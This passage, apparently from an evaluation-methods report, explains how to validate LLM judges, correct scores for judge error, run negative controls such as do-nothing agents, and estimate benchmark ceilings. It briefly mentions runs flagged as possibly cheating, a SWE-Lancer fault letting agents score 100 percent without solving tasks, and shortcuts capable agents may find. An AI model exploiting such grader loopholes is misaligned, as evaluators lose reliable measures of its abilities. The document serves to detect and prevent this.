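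METR reviews both the software and its results. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes running each task six times and using language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag runs that may have cheated. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change their scores. Reviewers also need to check a random sample of the unflagged runs that passed.

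Whoever reads the responses should decide whether each one is correct before seeing its grade, because it's easy to find reasons to agree with a grade you've already seen.

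## Whether human and model judges can be relied on

A fixed rule can't grade every kind of response. Good legal advice can take many forms, and a list of keywords won't reliably show whether a model refused a harmful request. In these cases evaluators need a judge, which is usually a language model because people are slow and expensive. A judge can be too strict or too lenient. A validation study checks for this by comparing the judge's verdicts with careful human labels.

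### How a validation study works

The evaluator first samples responses from every system being compared, on both easy and hard items. At least two people then label each response independently, using the judge's grading criteria but without seeing its verdicts. If they disagree, they discuss the response or a third person decides. The evaluator then compares the judge's verdicts with these final labels.

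Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna (2026) followed much of this procedure in *SciIntBench*, a benchmark that tests whether models refuse to help with research misconduct, such as fabricating data. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, judged 21,600 responses from 16 models. Three people independently labeled 1,000 of the responses, and the researchers compared the judges' labels with the human consensus. They also checked whether the judges favored models from their own companies. Any favoritism was small, since GPT-5.5 found only 0.98 percentage points more refusals than Claude did among responses from OpenAI's models, and 0.10 points more among those from Anthropic's.

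The choice of sample can greatly change how well a judge appears to perform. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, tested an automatic scorer that looks for unsupported claims about nonexistent films, cities and scientists. Its F1, which combines precision with the share of unsupported claims it catches, was 0.67 in a sample with extra difficult cases and 0.92 in a balanced sample. Difficult cases are useful for learning what mistakes a judge makes, but they don't show how often it makes them in the full evaluation.

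Reading the cases where human and model judges disagree also helps. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) used a language model to classify mistakes in bibliography entries. A person then relabeled 521 of them in shuffled order and agreed with the model on 80.4 percent. Most of the disagreements came from two recurring questions, one of which was how to treat an identifier that belongs to the preprint of a published paper. Clearer grading criteria might settle many of these cases without a better judge.

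### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of responses on which two raters give the same verdict. It's easy to understand, but it can be high for a useless judge. If people rate 98 percent of responses harmless, a judge that calls everything harmless agrees with them 98 percent of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *A* is the raw agreement and *E* is the agreement expected by chance, then

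κ = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

*E* is the agreement expected if each rater kept their usual share of "correct" verdicts but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, as with the judge that calls everything harmless.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

Here *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the ratings among the responses. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. It can also count ratings of 1 and 5 as a larger disagreement than ratings of 4 and 5.

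The right statistic depends on how many people rated each response and what kind of scale they used. *Measurement Without Validity*, by William Caban, gives these recommendations:

| Who rates the responses | Kind of rating | Suitable statistic |
|---|---|---|
| The same two raters for every response | Categories, such as correct or wrong | Cohen's kappa |
| The same two raters for every response | Ordered scale, such as 1 to 5 | Weighted kappa or Krippendorff's alpha |
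| The same two raters for every response | Continuous score | Intraclass correlation |
| Three or more raters, with the same number for every response | Categories | Fleiss' kappa |
| Three or more raters, with the same number for every response | Ordered scale or continuous score | Krippendorff's alpha |
| A varying number of raters, or some missing ratings | Any | Krippendorff's alpha |

Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. Fleiss' kappa extends kappa to panels, whose members can change from one response to the next. When an evaluator compares one judge with the final human labels, those labels count as a second rater, so Cohen's kappa suits correct-or-wrong verdicts.

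Many researchers report none of these statistics. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 gave no measure of agreement corrected for chance. Another five reported only raw agreement. Three language models repeated the classification from the papers' full text. The four raters (Caban and the models) agreed well on which statistic each paper used (an alpha of 0.83) but much less on whether it suited the study (0.54).

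The count of 26 papers can't be extended to the whole field, because Caban chose papers to illustrate different kinds of failure. Five of the 55 also had no ratings of their own, and several of the 26 describe benchmarks with fixed grading rules. Such rules leave no disagreement between raters to measure, but researchers can still compare the resulting grades with human ratings, and the agreement can be poor. In one study that Caban cites, text matching had a kappa of only 0.05 with human raters, compared with 0.57 for a single language model and 0.43 for a panel of three. Two people had a kappa of 0.84 with each other.

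The survey also gives a reason to be careful with judges' explanations. Caban asked the three language models to quote the passages that supported their classifications, and 8 to 10 percent of the quotations weren't in the papers.

### A judge that is too strict

High agreement doesn't guarantee an accurate score. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about South Korea's fire-safety laws. For 876 of the questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether a model's answer was factually correct and complete enough compared with the official answer from the National Fire Agency.

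To validate this judge, two of the researchers independently rated GPT-4o's own answers. They could consult the official answers and the relevant laws, and their kappa with each other was 0.88. The comparison with the judge came out as follows:

| | People: correct | People: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
| Judge: wrong | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

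Raw agreement is 61.2 + 27.1 = 88.3 percent. By chance, the judge and the people would both choose "correct" on 0.621 × 0.720 = 44.7 percent of answers and both choose "wrong" on 0.379 × 0.280 = 10.6 percent, for a total of 55.3 percent. Kappa is therefore

(0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553) ≈ 0.74

The judge marks 62.1 percent of the answers correct, almost 10 points below the human figure, even though many researchers would call its agreement with humans good. The gap arises because the judge wrongly rejects answers 12 times as often as it wrongly accepts them. Two models whose true scores are 10 points apart could easily appear equal if this judge graded only one of them.

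Chae and colleagues found that the judge, GPT-4o, often penalized answers that were more specific than the official one. It also sometimes rejected less detailed answers that were consistent with the facts and that people accepted. GPT-4o was grading its own answers, so one might have expected it to be too lenient.

Kappa doesn't show whether a judge is too strict or too generous. If the 0.9 and the 10.8 in the table traded places, raw agreement and kappa would stay the same, but the judge would be about 10 points too generous. Sensitivity and specificity measure the two kinds of error separately. Sensitivity is the share of truly correct answers that the judge accepts, here 61.2 / 72.0 = 85 percent. Specificity is the share of truly wrong answers that it rejects, here 27.1 / 28.0 = 96.8 percent.

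Kappa also depends on how many answers are correct. If the same judge, with the same sensitivity and specificity, graded a system that answers 95 percent of questions correctly, kappa would fall from 0.74 to 0.35. A difference in kappa between two studies may therefore reflect the systems' success rates as much as the judges' accuracy.

### Correcting the score

If an evaluator knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, it's possible to work back from the reported score to the true one. Let *θ* be the true share of correct responses, *q*₁ the sensitivity and *q*₀ the specificity. The judge accepts a share *q*₁ of the correct responses and a share 1 − *q*₀ of the wrong ones, so the reported score *p* is

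*p* = *θq*₁ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *q*₀)

Collecting the terms with *θ* gives *p* = *θ*(*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1) + 1 − *q*₀, and solving for *θ* gives

*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for language models used as judges.

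For the fire-safety answers, the corrected score is

(0.621 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.968 + 0.850 − 1) ≈ 0.72

The corrected score has to match the human figure, because the error rates come from the same answers. The formula is useful for answers that nobody has labeled. For example, the judge gave GPT-4o a score of 24.5 percent when GPT-4o received no legal texts and 59.0 percent when it received the right ones. If the judge's error rates were the same in both cases, the corrected scores are 26.0 and 68.2 percent, so the legal texts raised the score by 42 points rather than 34.

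The size of the correction depends on the system's true score, so adding the missing 10 points to every score would be a mistake. If a system answers 20 percent of questions correctly, this judge reports 19.6 percent, which needs almost no correction. Below a true score of about 18 percent, the reported score is too high, because most answers are wrong and the judge accepts more wrong answers than it rejects correct ones. The formula handles all these cases, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

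The same approach works for ratings with more than two categories, but the evaluator has to estimate how often the judge confuses each category with each of the others. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that assigned 1,000 conference papers to six categories and tended to avoid the extremes. On average, it rated 312 papers "weak accept" when the true number was 250, and the correction lowered the estimate to 265. A rarely used category may have too few labeled examples for a stable estimate, so they suggest merging such categories.

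### Rare behaviors

Small error rates matter most when the judge is looking for something rare. Suppose a judge checks responses for signs of deception and flags 5 percent of them. Here sensitivity is the share of deceptive responses that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of honest responses that it leaves alone. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.96, the corrected rate is

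(0.05 + 0.96 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.86 ≈ 1.2 percent

In 1,000 responses, about 12 are deceptive and the judge flags 10 or 11 of them. It also flags 4 percent of the 988 honest responses, or about 40. Roughly four in five flags are therefore false alarms, even though the judge classifies most deceptive and most honest responses correctly.

The corrected rate also depends heavily on the specificity. If the specificity were 0.95 instead of 0.96, false alarms alone would account for the whole 5 percent, and the corrected rate would be zero. If it were 0.97, the corrected rate would be 2.3 percent, about twice the rate at 0.96. An evaluator who has labeled only 100 honest responses can't tell which of these specificities is right.

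People can avoid much of this problem by reading every flagged response (50 per 1,000 in this example) and removing the false alarms. They also need to check a random sample of the unflagged responses, as in an audit of test items.

### How uncertain a corrected score is

Besides the usual sampling error, a corrected score is uncertain because the sensitivity and specificity are estimates. Suppose the judge grades *n* responses, and people have separately labeled *m*₁ correct responses and *m*₀ wrong ones. The variance of the corrected score is then approximately

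[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)²*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + *θ*²*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²

The terms in the brackets are the uncertainty from the test items, from the specificity and from the sensitivity. A weak judge makes the denominator small, which greatly increases the variance. The standard error is the square root of this variance. Lee and colleagues also adjust the estimates slightly, for example by adding one right and one wrong verdict to the counts for both sensitivity and specificity, so that the interval works better when there are few labels.

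Suppose people had labeled 200 of the fire-safety answers, 144 correct and 56 wrong, and the judge alone had graded another 1,000. The corrected score would be 72 percent, give or take about 6.5 points. The uncorrected score would be 62 percent, and its usual interval of plus or minus 3 points would be narrower but wouldn't include the true score. In Lee and colleagues' simulations with a weaker judge, uncorrected intervals almost never contained the true score, while corrected ones did about 95 percent of the time.

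An evaluator can often get a narrower interval from the same number of labels by choosing which responses to label. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of about 10 correct and 10 wrong responses to get rough error rates. The best ratio of wrong to correct responses is then approximately

*m*₀ / *m*₁ ≈ (1/*p* − 1) × √((1 − *q*₀)/(1 − *q*₁))

For the fire-safety judge, this gives about 44 wrong answers and 156 correct ones out of 200, fairly close to their natural proportions. For the deception judge, it gives about 185 honest responses and 15 deceptive ones, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the specificity. Even then, the 95 percent interval would run from zero to more than 4 percent. Narrowing it to plus or minus one percentage point would take about 2,000 labeled honest responses.

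An evaluator doesn't know which responses are correct until someone labels them. Existing labeled data can help, and the correction still works if that data has a different share of correct responses than the set being evaluated. But choosing which responses to label based on the judge's verdicts distorts the estimates unless the evaluator adjusts for it. For instance, if people mostly label responses that the judge accepted, the judge's sensitivity will look too high.

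Since people have to label responses anyway, they could grade a random sample and ignore the judge. In the fire-safety example, 200 human labels alone would give 72 percent, give or take 6.2 points, which is slightly more precise than the corrected score. The judge would help only if it graded many more answers, and even with an unlimited number, the margin would shrink only to about 5.4 points.

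Lee and colleagues worked out when a model judge is worth using. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal and below about 85 percent, human labels alone are more precise at every true score. At 90 percent, the judge helps when the true score is between about 17 and 83 percent. None of the seven judges they tested met the condition for being useful on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two models' responses, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, even the small model GPT-4.1-mini met it, so whether a judge is worth using depends on the task as well as the judge.

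### When the judge treats systems differently

The correction is riskier when comparing systems, because evaluators may measure the judge's error rates on one system and use them for all. Suppose system A answers 70 percent of questions correctly and system B 73 percent. The judge's specificity is 95 percent on both, but its sensitivity is 90 percent for A and only 80 percent for B, perhaps because B writes in an unusual style. The judge therefore gives A a score of 64.5 percent and B 59.8 percent. If the evaluator corrects both scores with A's error rates, A gets the right score of 70 percent but B gets 64.4. B now appears almost 6 points worse than A, compared with almost 5 in the raw scores, even though B is the better system.

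*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such a reversal in real data from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Fiedler summarizes a judge's quality as *J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. *J* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The correction divides by *J*, so a low *J* magnifies any mistake in the error rates.

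On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. A second judge had a similar gap. On math questions, both judges had smaller gaps, which could have been due to chance. An evaluator who validated a judge only on math would miss the problem in biology.

Evaluators can address this by labeling some responses from every system and comparing the judge's *J* between systems. If the values clearly differ, a shared correction isn't safe. But a difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that the error rates are equal, especially with few labels. Fiedler got more reliable results from a method that takes each system's score on its human-labeled responses and adjusts it according to how the judge's verdicts on those responses differ from its verdicts on the full test. This method also requires labels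 for every system, so it gives up much of the saving.

The same problem can affect comparisons between prompts. In the balanced sample in Crayton's study, the scorer wrongly flagged between 2.6 and 33.3 percent of acceptable responses, depending on the prompt. These rates are based on few responses, and chance could explain the differences. But Crayton also compared the scorer with a separate language model on the same 300 pairs of responses. In the scorer's ratings, a prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points compared with a neutral prompt. In the separate model's ratings, the increase was 2.3 points, and the true increase could easily be zero. No person labeled these responses, so the study shows that the result depends on the rater but can't establish which rater was right.

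Crayton also tried the correction on another pair of prompts, with error rates from 48 responses per prompt. The apparent effect of 11.3 points shrank to 3.2, with an interval from −15 to +20. Labeling the matched responses directly gave a much narrower interval, from 2 to 12. If an evaluation compares two systems or prompts, human labels are probably best used on responses from both.

### When the judge can't follow the answer

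A judge's errors may also become more common as questions get harder. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) studied Omni-MATH, a benchmark of 4,428 olympiad-level math problems. Its developers had trained a language model called Omni-Judge to compare answers with the answer key. Ballon and colleagues removed problems that such a judge can't grade, like those that ask for a proof, and gave the other 4,181 to five leading models. They graded the answers with both Omni-Judge and a more capable model, GPT-5 mini.

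Switching the judge from Omni-Judge to GPT-5 mini moved Gemini 3 Pro into first place. On the hardest quarter of the problems, Omni-Judge gave one model a score 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did and another a score almost 4 points higher, so no single correction could fix both.

The judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, and two mathematicians examined 100 of these disagreements. They attributed 14 to faults in the benchmark, such as an incomplete answer key. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4 percent of the rest, usually because it did not recognize that two expressions were equal. In one case, the only difference was a simplified fraction.

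Omni-Judge's 96.4 percent error rate applies only to answers on which the judges disagreed, and those 338 answers are only 8 percent of GPT-5's total. If the judges were right whenever they agreed, Omni-Judge misgraded about 7 percent of all the answers. That is a lot for a benchmark on which the best models score around 85 percent.

The judges can also agree and both be wrong. On 28 of the problems the researchers had set aside, GPT-5 correctly pointed out that a necessary figure was missing. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 responses wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong. People therefore also need to check a sample of the responses on which the judges agree.

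A more capable judge doesn't make up for a bad answer key either. One problem asked for all pairs of whole numbers with a certain property, and the key listed four pairs but left out others, such as 9 and 2. GPT-5 gave a more general answer that included the missing pairs. The judge, GPT-5 mini, rejected it because it had been told to treat the key as correct.

### When experts disagree

All of this treats the final human labels as the truth, but experts often disagree. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, pairs of experts who checked responses against detailed criteria had a kappa of only 0.59. Two of the three language models tested agreed with the experts slightly more than the experts agreed with each other. Caban cites a more extreme case, in which three psychiatrists rating chatbots' responses about mental health agreed less than chance would predict (their alpha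 was negative). One could object that such tasks have no true score, so a judge's sensitivity and specificity are meaningless.

How serious this objection is depends on the task. The two people who graded the fire-safety answers mostly agreed, since they had the official answers and the laws in front of them. Whether two mathematical expressions are equal is a matter of fact, even if experts need time to work it out. The objection is much stronger for ratings of qualities such as empathy or helpfulness.

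Disagreement can also be a sign of vague criteria. If one psychiatrist rates warmth and another rates medical accuracy, they may disagree about what to measure more than about the responses. Caban's advice in such cases is to define the quality better instead of accepting a lower standard of agreement. (What standard is high enough depends on the decision.)

Some disagreement between human judges will remain, and evaluators can compare a model judge's disagreement with it. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compares a model judge with five experts. On one of its three measures, the judge's kappa with the combined expert labels was 0.77, while kappas between pairs of experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.88. This suggests that replacing an expert with the judge would make little difference.

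But *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) warns that when people disagree, combining their labels often makes judges appear to match or surpass them. This is partly because combining labels cancels out individual mistakes. Suppose three people and a judge are each right 80 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are independent. Any two of the people agree with each other on 68 percent of questions, but the judge agrees with the majority on 74 percent, so it looks better than a person although it is only as good. A fairer test compares the judge with each expert separately. The study of scientific laws also did this, and the kappas ranged from 0.66 to 0.88, so its judge still compares well.

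Sometimes more than one verdict is reasonable. A joke may be offensive on one reading and harmless on another, but a rater who has to choose one label can't record both. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) reports that the judge chosen by common validation methods performed 34 percent worse than one chosen by a method that allows for several correct ratings. Evaluators can collect the data such a method needs by letting raters mark every verdict they consider reasonable.

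Another option is to redefine the score as the share of experts who would accept a typical response, rather than the share of responses that are correct. This is well defined even if the experts never agree. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that subjective tasks may need such a target, but their method doesn't yet model disagreement among people. When comparing systems, an evaluator can also calculate the result separately with each expert's labels. If the same system wins every time, the experts' disagreement doesn't affect which system to choose.

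## What a system without the skill scores

Even when a grader applies its rule correctly, a system may pass some items by luck or by doing nothing. Evaluators can measure how often this happens with a negative control, a system that can't have the skill, such as a program that returns nothing or picks answers at random. They run it through the same harness as real systems. Its score is the floor, and a real system's score means little until they compare it with that floor.

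### An agent that does nothing

The best-known example comes from the airline section of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. In each of its 50 tasks, an agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes reservations in a database, and has to follow the airline's rules. The do-nothing agent that Zhu and colleagues tested returned only empty responses, yet it passed 38 percent of the tasks. An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored 35 percent.

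The do-nothing agent passed because the right response to some requests is to refuse. *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken* (Kang, 2025) gives the example of a customer who wants to cancel a ticket and get a refund. A good agent looks up the ticket, finds that it's non-refundable and turns down the request, so the database doesn't change. τ-bench checks only the database and, on some tasks, whether the agent's replies contain certain text. An agent that never looks up the ticket also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes too.

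The do-nothing agent's three-point lead over the GPT-4o agent is only one or two tasks. The GPT-4o agent may still have some skill, since it may have passed tasks that require a change to the database, but its score of 35 percent alone doesn't show whether it did. τ-bench also measures how often an agent succeeds at the same task several times in a row, which lowers most real agents' scores but leaves the do-nothing agent at 38 percent.

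An agent can score below the floor. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested 14 models on the same 50 tasks, and at least seven scored below the 38 percent floor. GPT-5 scored 30 percent. DeepSeek R1 scored 10 percent, or five tasks, so it failed at least 14 of the 19 tasks that an inactive agent passes, probably because it made changes that the rules didn't allow. The refusal tasks therefore do test something useful, but an agent that does nothing gets the same credit as one that understands the rules.

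Probably no one has fully fixed this fault. The code repository for UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist* includes a patch, but Sierra, the company that owns the benchmark, may not have adopted it. In March 2026, Sierra released a new version with many corrections to the airline, retail and telecom tasks, but its announcement, *τ³-Bench*, doesn't mention the do-nothing result. According to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), the airline section still relies on the database and required-text checks. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reports that the airline and retail sections of τ²-bench, the previous version, contain many tasks where the agent should refuse. A do-nothing agent would therefore probably still pass some airline tasks, but finding out how many would require a new run.

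The retail section has a much lower floor. Zhu and colleagues measured it at 6 percent, while *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that an empty run passes 5 of the original benchmark's 115 retail tasks, or about 4 percent. When the same researchers corrupted one of the database changes in a run that had passed, the grader rejected it. So the grader can detect incorrect work, even though it sometimes passes a run that does nothing.

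Repairing other faults can also change the floor. Princeton's *Benchmark* page describes a cleaned version of the airline section that keeps 26 of the 50 tasks and leaves out those with problems such as wrong answer keys. The floor is now 73 percent if all 19 tasks that the do-nothing agent passed are still there, and zero if none are. Evaluators should repeat the negative control after every revision. This costs almost nothing because a do-nothing agent makes no calls to a model, whereas the leaderboard's run of Claude Opus 4.1 on the 50 airline tasks cost $180.

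### Other negative controls

The harness may score an empty answer differently from a missing one. ConditionalQA asks questions about policy documents, and some of the questions have no answer. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) reports that an empty answer could get full credit on an unanswerable question. A missing answer got no credit, but the original scoring program also left the question out of the total, so a missing answer hurt the score less than a wrong one. A revised program counts every question.

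*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) avoids this problem by replacing each missing answer with an uninformative one, such as a random label or a confidence of 0.5. An agent that gives no answers then gets the same score as one that guesses.

If a judge reads the agent's own account of its work, evaluators also need to test an account with no work behind it. *BIABench* (2026), a benchmark for analyzing biological images, has two negative controls: an empty folder, and a report that describes a complete analysis but comes with no results. Both scored zero for results on every task, and the judge gave the report no credit for the method it described.

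For multiple-choice tests, the simplest control is random guessing. With four options, guessing gets 25 percent of items right on average. On a test of only 100 items, luck will usually put a guesser's score between 17 and 33 percent, so a model that scores 30 percent may have no skill.

A constant answer can do better than random guessing. If the right answer to 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions is "no," a program that always answers "no" scores 70 percent, while a random guesser averages 50 percent. When controls give different scores, the highest is the best estimate of the floor.

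Another control is to show a model the answer options without the question. Suppose a model scores 40 percent this way on a 400-item test with four options. Guessing would average 25 percent, with a standard error of about 2 points, so luck can't explain the score. The wording may be giving answers away, for example if the right option is usually the longest and most carefully qualified. The model may also have seen the test in training and recognized the options. Testing the model on newly written items in the same style can help separate these explanations.

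A high score without the question doesn't always mean the test is flawed, though. If only one option is a true statement, a model can pick it out using the knowledge the test is meant to measure. Someone therefore has to read the items the model passed. Stronger models are also likely to be better at spotting clues, so evaluators should run this control with the same models they plan to compare.

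### The correction for guessing

If a test has a known floor, a simple formula estimates how many items a system could solve without guessing. Suppose a system knows the answers to a share *a* of the items and guesses the rest, with a probability *g* of being right each time. Its score *s* is then

*s* = *a* + (1 − *a*)*g*

and solving for *a* gives

*a* = (*s* − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

On a four-option test, *g* is 0.25. A system that scores 70 percent has a corrected score of (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 60 percent. Out of 100 questions, it got 60 right through skill and guessed the other 40, getting 10 of those right. A score of 25 percent becomes zero, and 100 percent stays the same.

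This is the formula for correcting a judge's errors, with a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 1 − *g*, because a lucky guess has the same effect on the score as a false acceptance. The correction increases sampling error. With 100 items, the margin of error is about 9 points around a score of 70 percent and about 12 points around the corrected score.

The formula assumes that a system either can identify the right answer or picks at random among all the options. A system that can rule out two of the four options on every item, but has to pick at random between the other two, scores about 50 percent. Its corrected score is 33 percent, although it can't identify the right answer to any item. The formula also underrates systems that leave items blank when they can't identify the answer. A system that answers 60 percent of the items correctly and leaves the rest blank gets a corrected score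 of only 47 percent.

A larger problem arises when the guessable items are all in one part of the test. Take a test with 50 yes-or-no items and 50 items that require a written answer nobody could guess. The overall floor is 25 percent, the same as on a four-option test. Now compare two systems that each know half of the answers:

| | Yes-or-no items passed | Written items passed | Score | Corrected score |
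|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A, which knows only the written answers | 25 of 50, by guessing | 50 of 50 | 75% | 67% |
| System B, which knows only the yes-or-no answers | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 50% | 33% |

Both corrected scores should be 50 percent. The formula assumes that a system has the same chance of a lucky guess on every item it doesn't know. But system A had a 50 percent chance on each of those items, and system B had none. Correcting the two parts separately gives the right result, because each part has a single floor.

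Some real benchmarks have a mixture like this. Miserendino, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe one in *Introducing the SWE-Lancer benchmark*. It contains more than 1,400 freelance software tasks. In some, the model must write working code. In others, it chooses between technical proposals, so it could get some right by guessing.

On τ-bench, the correction can be even more misleading, because a real agent may fail the tasks that a do-nothing agent passes. One agent might complete all 31 tasks that need some action but wrongly grant all 19 requests it should refuse. Another might refuse all 19 and complete 12 of the other 31. Both score 62 percent, and the formula corrects both scores to 39 percent. That matches the second agent's success rate on the 31 action tasks, but the first agent completed all of them. Separate scores for the two groups of tasks would show that the first agent fails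 to refuse requests it should, while the second fails most of the tasks that need action.

### What to do about a high floor

The most thorough remedy is to repair the items. For τ-bench's airline section, that could mean pairing each refusal task with a nearly identical one in which the ticket is refundable, and giving credit only if the agent handles both correctly. An agent that does nothing would fail every pair, and so would one that grants every request. Someone would have to write the extra tasks. Deleting every refusal task would avoid that work and also bring the do-nothing score down to zero, but the benchmark would no longer test whether agents turn down forbidden requests.

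Another remedy is to require positive evidence of work. In the refund example, the agent might pass only if it also tells the customer the right reason for the refusal. Checking this would probably require a validated judge. Sierra has moved partly in this direction. In the new version, 112 of the 114 retail tasks allow a language model to check written statements about what should have happened, but only 40 of those tasks have any such statements. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses the airline tasks from τ²-bench, has a judge record whether the agent followed the airline's policy. This doesn't count toward the score, which keeps the results comparable with the original benchmark but leaves the fault in place.

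Evaluators who can't change a benchmark can still report the floor, the score a system gets without the skill, beside each result. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist calls for developers to include results for trivial agents, but when Zhu and colleagues assessed OSWorld and KernelBench, neither benchmark had any. Claude Opus 4.1's leaderboard score of 54 percent on the airline tasks is only 16 points above the floor of 38 percent. When the floor comes from one group of items, as it does here, reporting a separate score for each group is even more informative.

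### Why a low floor isn't enough

A high score from a negative control proves that something is wrong. A benchmark can still be flawed when its negative controls score low, because finding a shortcut can take a lot of ability, which they lack.

A security fault in SWE-Lancer made it possible to score 100 percent without solving any task. A do-nothing agent would probably have missed the fault, because it would have left the bugs in the original code and scored zero on the coding tasks. The checklist's repository suggests a repair. OpenAI, which created SWE-Lancer, updated the dataset in July 2025, but its note mentions only that the tasks no longer need internet access while they run, so it's unclear whether OpenAI has fixed the fault.

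Evaluators also test graders with deliberately wrong solutions, which are a more demanding negative control. In *AGIBenchmark*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked that an agent completed none of their 24 types of task if it stopped immediately. They also wrote 147 wrong solutions, including some that relied on outdated information, and confirmed that each one failed as intended. Four reviewers then searched for loopholes, and the team fixed the ones they found.

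These checks are much stronger than a single empty run, but they cover only shortcuts someone thought of. A more capable agent may find others, so people should also read a sample of its successful runs to see how it passed.

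## Whether the top score can be reached

Even a flawless system can score below 100 percent. Some answer keys are wrong, some tests reject correct work, some tasks depend on files that no longer exist, and a time limit can cut off a correct solution. The ceiling is the highest score a fully capable system could get on the test as built. A score of 80 percent is close to the best possible if the ceiling is 82, but leaves a lot of room for improvement if the ceiling is 100.

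The ceiling also determines when a benchmark stops being useful for tracking progress. Anthropic calls an evaluation saturated when an agent passes all the solvable tasks, which could happen at a score of 85 percent. If scores level off and nobody has estimated the ceiling, it's hard to tell whether the models have stopped improving or have already passed every solvable task.

### Four ways to estimate the ceiling

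One way to estimate the highest reachable score is to run a reference solution for every item through the full harness. If 94 of 100 pass, the estimated ceiling is 94 percent. This is usually too high, because the person who wrote a reference solution knows what the grader expects. A reference solution can pass where another correct repair would fail, as with pylint-4551. Running it also doesn't test whether an agent can interpret vague instructions or finish within its time limit.

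Reference solutions can also miss that a task's answer varies between runs. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce results from published research using the original code and data. The benchmark's developers had run the code three times and got the same answer each time. Later, several agents failed the task without making a visible mistake, so the researchers ran the code twice more and found that the answer varies. If a program gives its usual answer 80 percent of the time, three runs will all give that answer about half the time.

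When the answer key comes from a noisy experiment, a repeat of the experiment can serve as the reference solution. *AssayBench* (2026) tests how well models predict the top genes in laboratory screens. Using one run of an experiment to predict a repeat scored nearly twice as high as the best language model. The best possible score may be higher still, because both runs contain random error and a perfect prediction of the underlying result would not.

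Evaluators can also have qualified people take the test under the same limits as the AI system. This usually underestimates the highest reachable score, since people make mistakes and work slowly. In an experiment by Nadgir and colleagues, five people with master's degrees in data science had three hours to reproduce a result from a paper. They ran out of time in 5 of 25 attempts without AI, but in none of 25 attempts with an AI agent. Based on the unaided attempts alone, an evaluator would conclude that the highest reachable score is at most 80 percent, even though the main obstacle in those five attempts was time.

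For subjective labels, researchers can estimate the highest achievable score from how much people disagree, but the estimate depends heavily on the statistical method. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) compares methods on GoEmotions, a set of online comments labeled with emotions. The estimated ceiling is about 85 percent accuracy with one method and about 61.5 percent with another. The best of five models scored 61.8 percent, which is about 23 points below the first ceiling and roughly equal to the second.

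An easier way to estimate the highest reachable score is to find the share of items that at least one system has passed. This estimate can be too low, because a better system may solve more, or too high, because some passes may come from guessing, shortcuts or contamination. Testing a variety of systems can reveal more solvable items. On a revised version of CORE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 32 of 39 tasks with each of two scaffolds, but the results differed on 12 tasks, so it failed only one task with both. It passed that task with a third scaffold.

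Reviewers can read every item that the best systems still fail and decide whether the system or the test was at fault. This is practical only when few failures remain. Reviewers who are too quick to blame the test will underestimate the highest reachable score. Because they read only the failures, all reviewers will also miss items that systems passed for the wrong reason.

### How CORE-Bench went from 42 to 95 percent

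CORE-Bench is the best-documented example of such a review. Kapoor (2025), in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, explains how Claude Opus 4.5's score on the hardest version more than doubled within about a week. The number of tasks passed follows from the percentages on the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard:

| Scaffold and grading | Tasks passed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent, original grading | 19 of 45 | 42% |
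| Claude Code, original grading | 35 of 45 | 78% |
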